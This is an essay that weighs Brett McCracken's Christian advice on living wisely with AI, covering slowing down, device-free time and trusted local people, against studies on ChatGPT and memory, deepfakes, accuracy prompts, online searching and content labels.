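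The 47% figure probably comes from a count of brain connections in a single range of brain-wave frequencies, which was 79 for the unaided writers and 42 for the ChatGPT users. It compares two groups doing a task in different ways, not a change in anyone's connectivity over time. The ChatGPT group were also not heavy users, since the researchers had told them to use it. Lower connectivity during the task doesn't show that ChatGPT weakened their brains, just as using your legs less while driving to work than you would while walking doesn't show that your legs have weakened.

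A fourth session was more relevant to McCracken's question. Eighteen participants returned and swapped conditions, so nine who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than in people who had practised writing unaided. But nine is a very small group, and the unaided writers had done the same task three times before, so practice could explain the difference. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to describe the findings as brain damage.

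A simpler result from the first session gives McCracken better support. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. People who haven't taken in their own argument will have trouble noticing a mistake in it. But the study tested essay writing and memory, not whether people who rely on chatbots become worse at judging which sources to believe, the loss that would matter most to his account.

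### Misformation

In March 2026 The Gospel Coalition published an article arguing that accuracy is not the main problem. Acts Social's repost, *The Danger of AI Isn’t Misinformation. It’s Mis-Formation* (2026), names no author, so the argument should not be credited to McCracken. "Formation" here means the slow shaping of a person's character and habits, which Christians hope will make them more like Christ.

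The article describes a man who asks AI to summarise a chapter of the Bible because studying it feels inefficient, and a woman who asks it to reassure her that she is saved when she could pray or talk to her church. Both may get sound answers, but on this view the habit harms them because they come to expect quick answers, lose patience with difficulty and stop turning to their pastors and friends. McCracken makes a similar point about his own reading. On the morning of the interview he had three chapters of Numbers to read, and thought a 30-second summary from ChatGPT would have deprived him of something.

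One advantage of this argument over "AI informs" is that it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. But its title presents a choice that people don't face, because a habit of asking a chatbot first does more damage when the chatbot is wrong, and McCracken acknowledges that AI sometimes gives false information. Part of the case is theological. If God intends Christians to receive counsel through Scripture and the church, good advice from a machine can still be a loss. A reader without that belief may see only that a woman got a helpful answer at two in the morning, when nobody at her church was awake.

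Researchers could test the claim that AI shortens attention and weakens ties to other people, but the article offers imagined cases and no data. Christian benchmarks can't supply that data. In *The Flourishing AI Benchmark*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) call alignment "fundamentally a formation problem" and describe chatbots as a kind of religious instruction, but their test, like Graham's, scores single answers. To measure how a chatbot affects its users' habits, researchers would have to follow the users for months and compare them with similar people who had asked a pastor, a friend or nobody.

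## His remedy: slow down, choose sources carefully and rely on people you know

McCracken's advice for the age of AI is mostly about how to live rather than how to check information. His essay for Logos recommends that people who want to be wise slow down, grow in love and worship, and embrace embodied reality. In the 2026 interview with The Gospel Coalition, he added that people should keep making the kinds of effort that shape them, set aside time without devices, and take personal questions to God and a pastor before turning to a chatbot.

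### What each habit is for

McCracken wants people to slow down because AI answers so quickly that they may start trying to think at its pace. He grants that speed brings more information, but he believes that people working toward an answer learn things the answer leaves out. For instance, an AI summary of *Crime and Punishment* can give the plot and themes but can't replace the time spent reading the novel. He recommends poetry, stillness and rest. Someone who isn't rushing is more likely to notice that something is odd, though none of these practices is a method for catching falsehoods.

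McCracken doesn't value friction, meaning effort or delay in a task, for its own sake. He would gladly let AI read the terms and conditions of a subscription and flag anything worrying, since nobody reads them anyway. But he doesn't want pastors to hand their sermons over to AI, because wrestling with the biblical text is part of what forms a pastor. His test is whether the effort builds virtues such as patience and diligence. This test doesn't account for the consequences of AI mistakes. He also counts summarising a 90-page legal document as menial work, but a mistake in the summary could be expensive, and a user who skipped the document won't notice it.

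Checking a claim is also a form of friction, though McCracken's examples don't include it. In an article for WORLD, Samuel D. James tells Christians to welcome "the difficulty and inconvenience of verifying" because God values truth.

Unmediated time is time spent without a phone, computer or AI. McCracken tries to keep the first half-hour of his day free of devices so he can read the Bible or pray, and he goes for walks without his phone. He also defends daydreaming, which has given him some of his best ideas for articles. These habits guard against falsehood mainly by reducing how much people see, so they also lead people to see fewer corrections and less true news.

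McCracken considers love and worship essential to wisdom, and both concern character. People can't use love to check whether a picture is real, but those who defended the fake picture of Willie Nelson needed a reason to care that it was fake. McCracken offers one when he asks Christians to be "ruthlessly committed to truth".

McCracken cites the apostle Paul's advice to live quietly and mind one's own affairs in support of embodied, local life. Such a life deals directly with false content, but only content about nearby events, as the fake footage of Dubai showed. The notes to his 2025 appearance on Michael Easley inContext apply the idea to churches, recommending physical Bibles and worship without devices.

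McCracken's rule for personal questions comes from James 1:5, which tells anyone who lacks wisdom to ask God. For example, he says someone wondering about a romantic relationship would do better to pray and talk to a pastor than to ask ChatGPT. But a business professor writing for The Gospel Coalition reports that four in ten Gen Z and millennial adults consider spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. McCracken intends the rule for decisions that need wisdom, not for news stories, though a pastor can sometimes spot a fake too.

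### The sermon Billy Graham never preached

Joshua Pauling, the vicar of a Lutheran church in Charlotte, North Carolina, writes in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy that a church member sent him a YouTube link to a sermon attributed to the evangelist Billy Graham and asked what he thought. The voice sounded like a young Graham, but something about the phrasing and inflection bothered him. Then the preacher mentioned a 2016 Vatican document. The real Graham was alive that year, but he had held his last official crusade in 2005. The preacher later asked for comments below the video and, near the end, recommended another video on the screen.

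Pauling concluded the audio was a deepfake. The channel was full of supposed Graham recordings. This one got more than half a million views within a few weeks, though he suspects some of the viewers were bots.

Taking the time to listen gave Pauling the chance to notice the slips. Someone who played only the first minute would probably have missed the recommendation near the end. Background knowledge mattered at least as much, because a patient listener who didn't know when Graham had preached could have heard the document's Latin title and thought nothing of it. A trusted relationship also helped. The member believed the sermon was genuine, and the fake came to light because the member was in the habit of talking to a pastor about sermons.

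A more careful fake would have defeated all three. Its maker could have removed the slips in a few minutes, leaving Pauling with only a feeling about the voice, and he says he is too young to have heard many of Graham's sermons. McCracken's test of comparing a doubtful passage with Scripture would not have helped either, because a sermon Graham never preached can still be orthodox. Someone would have had to look for a record of when and where he preached it and for an archive that held the recording, a search whose result wouldn't depend on how good the fake sounded.

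### Does thinking longer help?

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested whether thinking time changes what people believe. They recruited 1,012 people online and showed each one 16 political headlines from social media. Half were true and half false, and each half was split evenly between headlines that suited Republicans and ones that suited Democrats. One group answered once, with no time limit. The other group first had to answer within seven seconds, about the time it takes to read a headline, while memorising a pattern of dots. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked to give a second answer.

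People believed fewer false headlines on the second look, while their belief in the true ones didn't fall. A pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines had a similar result.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about whether people believe false news because of haste or party loyalty. If people used the extra time to defend their own side, the gap in belief between headlines that suited their party and those that didn't should have grown. It stayed about the same, so thinking longer corrected some mistakes but made people neither more nor less partisan. This supports McCracken's complaint about haste better than it supports his hope that slower readers will consider the other side.

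Few of these participants believed the false headlines to begin with, so the result may not hold for people who are easily fooled. Belief was more common in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, whose respondents in 27 European countries rated 34% of fake headlines about the war in Ukraine as mostly or completely real.

Extra time also helps people recognise AI-made images, up to a point. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a public website with more than 37,000 people in its main phase. After the first five images, the site randomly chose how long each person could see the next one. People recognised 72% of the AI images after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. With real photographs, accuracy reached 77% at five seconds and did not improve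 with more time.

The share of AI images that fooled most viewers fell from 43% with one second of viewing to 17% with twenty seconds, and stayed at 17% with unlimited time. The images were made with 2024 software, which often left errors that a patient viewer could find.

More recent evidence also supports slowing down, but it is weaker. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people who spent more than 34 seconds on an item correctly judged whether AI had made it 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for faster answers. They were also better at judging whether it was true, at 74.1% against 67.3%. Pavão likewise found that people who looked at images longer did better. Neither study assigned the times at random, so the slower answers may have come from more careful people. The slower participants in *Interrupting the Chain* were still much better at judging whether an item was true than who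 or what had made it, which is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to avoid believing something false.

These experiments tested pauses lasting seconds, while McCracken recommends a slower way of life. They don't show whether someone who takes a phone-free walk in the morning will spend longer on a headline that evening.

### Asking the question before sharing

McCracken's question about whether to retweet something resembles the accuracy prompt, a short message psychologists have tested that gets people to think about whether news is accurate before deciding whether to share it. Pennycook and Rand's *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022) combined 20 of their group's experiments, with a total of 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10%.

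*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports a much larger figure from the 20 experiments, a 72% increase in "sharing discernment", which is the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and their willingness to share false ones. Both figures can be right if the gap was small to start with. Suppose people would share 34 of every 100 true headlines and 30 of every 100 false ones. If a prompt reduces the number of false headlines they would share by 10%, to 27, the gap grows from four to seven, a 75% increase. People would still share many false headlines.

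In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, a separate team (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated an earlier experiment on COVID-19 headlines but had more trouble finding an effect from accuracy prompts. The effect was not significant among the first 701 participants, and it was small after the team added 882 more. It is also unclear whether prompts work on the few people who share very large amounts of misinformation, because surveys may not reach them.

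A prompt can help only people who can judge accuracy once they stop to think. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) point out in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* that people often can't do this with deepfake images. McCracken's question about retweeting has the same limit, because a person may ask it sincerely, look again at a convincing fake and decide that sharing it is fine.

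### Checking a claim and checking its source

A careful reader who doubts a story will probably search for it online, but searching can make people more likely to believe a false story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on this effect. In the first, 3,006 Americans judged articles within two days of publication, and the researchers encouraged half of them to search online first. This encouragement raised the chance that they would call an article true when professional fact-checkers had rated it false by 5.7 percentage points, or 19%.

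In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The third experiment used the same articles several months later, to give fact-checks time to appear, and searching still increased belief in the false ones.

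In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded the Google results people saw. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches containing that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches for famine without the word "engineered" returned none. Reliable outlets are unlikely to use the phrase, so anyone who copies it tends to find other sites repeating the same story. Across all the false articles, searches that used the headline or web address returned an unreliable source 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches.

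People who saw only very reliable results were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. This suggests that poor results cause the problem. But the wording of people's searches helped determine their results, so those who got poor results may have differed in other ways too.

In the first experiment, searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 percentage points, so it seems to have made them more trusting in general, including of some things they shouldn't have trusted. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite with 104 people, who considered false videos and their speakers less credible after searching. The topic can't explain the disagreement, because the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues also concerned COVID-19. The YouTube study was much smaller, though, and its participants rated how credible a video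 seemed, not whether its claims were true.

These results suggest that pasting a headline into Google may leave someone more confident in a falsehood, which complicates Novella's assurance that most items take only a minute or two to check. It is safer to ask who published the story and what independent sources think of the publisher. Educators call this lateral reading because the reader leaves the page to learn about it elsewhere. Geissler and colleagues cite research in which training of this kind helped people judge written misinformation, but they consider the method too slow and demanding for everyday use. They say the same of searching for an image's earlier appearances.

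The researchers' own training was quicker. It taught some of their 1,200 American participants to look for errors such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, while others were trained by different methods or, for comparison, not at all. The training raised people's accuracy on deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without making them doubt real photographs. But lessons in spotting errors become less useful as software makers fix them, while asking where an image came from doesn't go out of date in the same way.

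McCracken's habits offer an answer to the complaint that checking sources takes too long. Someone who follows his rule of going online only for a purpose may have just two or three claims to check a week, and so has time to check them properly. He doesn't make this argument, but it may be the best practical case for his advice. People still have to learn how to check sources, though.

### When the people you know are wrong

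Relying on people you know works only if they are reliable. If Pauling had believed the Graham sermon was real and played it on a Sunday, his congregation would have had more reason to accept it than strangers on YouTube did, because they trust him.

Meeting in person did not keep synthetic media out of one large Texas church, despite what McCracken and Pauling might hope. Christian Daily's *Synthetic saints and the death of truth* describes a service at Prestonwood Baptist Church in September 2025, days after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed. The pastor played a clip in which Kirk's cloned voice spoke about faith and martyrdom. He told the congregation that AI had made it, and they gave it a standing ovation. They weren't deceived, but Kirk had never said those words, and the church setting gave them the weight of his own testimony.

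One service can't show whether churches generally protect their members from false beliefs. A better test would compare weekly attenders with people who share their theology and politics but seldom go. Comparing evangelicals with other Americans wouldn't be enough, because some people who call themselves evangelical rarely attend church and party loyalty could explain any difference. Weekly attenders should believe fewer conspiracy theories than similar people who seldom go if McCracken is right, but at least as many if congregations mostly repeat what their members have seen online. Neither the Logos essay nor Pauling's article offers such a comparison.

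McCracken's ranking allows for churches that go wrong. It gives the Bible more authority than the church, so members can use the Bible to correct a pastor. If he repeats a rumour about a politician, they can remind him of the commandment against false witness and ask how he knows. This safeguard gives a congregation that accepts the Bible's authority a reason to stop spreading unchecked claims, but it can't establish whether the rumour is true. Members who share a political outlook may also overlook the passages that would challenge them, as Dyer's story about the prophet Micah suggests.

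Sources from outside the congregation can help with that, including the old books McCracken recommends. In Christian Scholar's Review, Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, similarly recommends keeping the Sabbath, limiting AI-driven media and reading old books, including the Bible. He borrows the last idea from C. S. Lewis, who thought people who read only modern books become blind to certain truths. An old book can expose an assumption that everyone in a church shares, but it can't show whether a video from last week is real.

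### What personal habits leave undone

McCracken places some of the blame on companies that profit from attention. In the interview, Watkin recalls him saying elsewhere that AI companies employ rooms full of behavioural psychologists to keep people on their platforms. Yet the remedies he gives in the interview are all things individuals can do with their own time. He doesn't propose a label, a platform rule or a law in either the interview or the Logos essay. That is understandable in someone giving spiritual advice, but it leaves users to resist the companies' methods on their own.

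Some harms also reach people who use their phones wisely. In July 2026 Meta launched a feature that let people generate images from public Instagram accounts unless the account holders opted out. Taking phone-free walks did not protect them. Giatti reports in *AI has an 'impersonation problem', American Bible Society warns* that a Hollywood talent agency and the actors' union objected, and that Meta withdrew the feature from Instagram after three days. Public pressure protected even people who may never have heard of the feature.

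The same article quotes Bryce Allison, the American Bible Society's chief technology officer, who urges pastors to warn their congregations about AI-generated videos that ask for donations in their name. He thinks every ministry should decide in advance how its people can tell whether a message is genuine. A church could, for instance, promise never to ask for money by video and give members a number to call if they get such a request. This fits with McCracken's trust in people who know each other, and members wouldn't have to recognise a cloned voice by ear.

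Labels could help with some of McCracken's concerns, such as whether a person made a song. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, notes that an "AI-generated" label shows where something came from, not whether it is true. For example, a chatbot can correctly summarise a medical guideline that a person has lied about. The review also cites research in which an "AI-written" label made messages seem less persuasive even when a person had written them. To warn people about false claims, a platform needs a separate label, which it can apply only after somebody has checked the claims.
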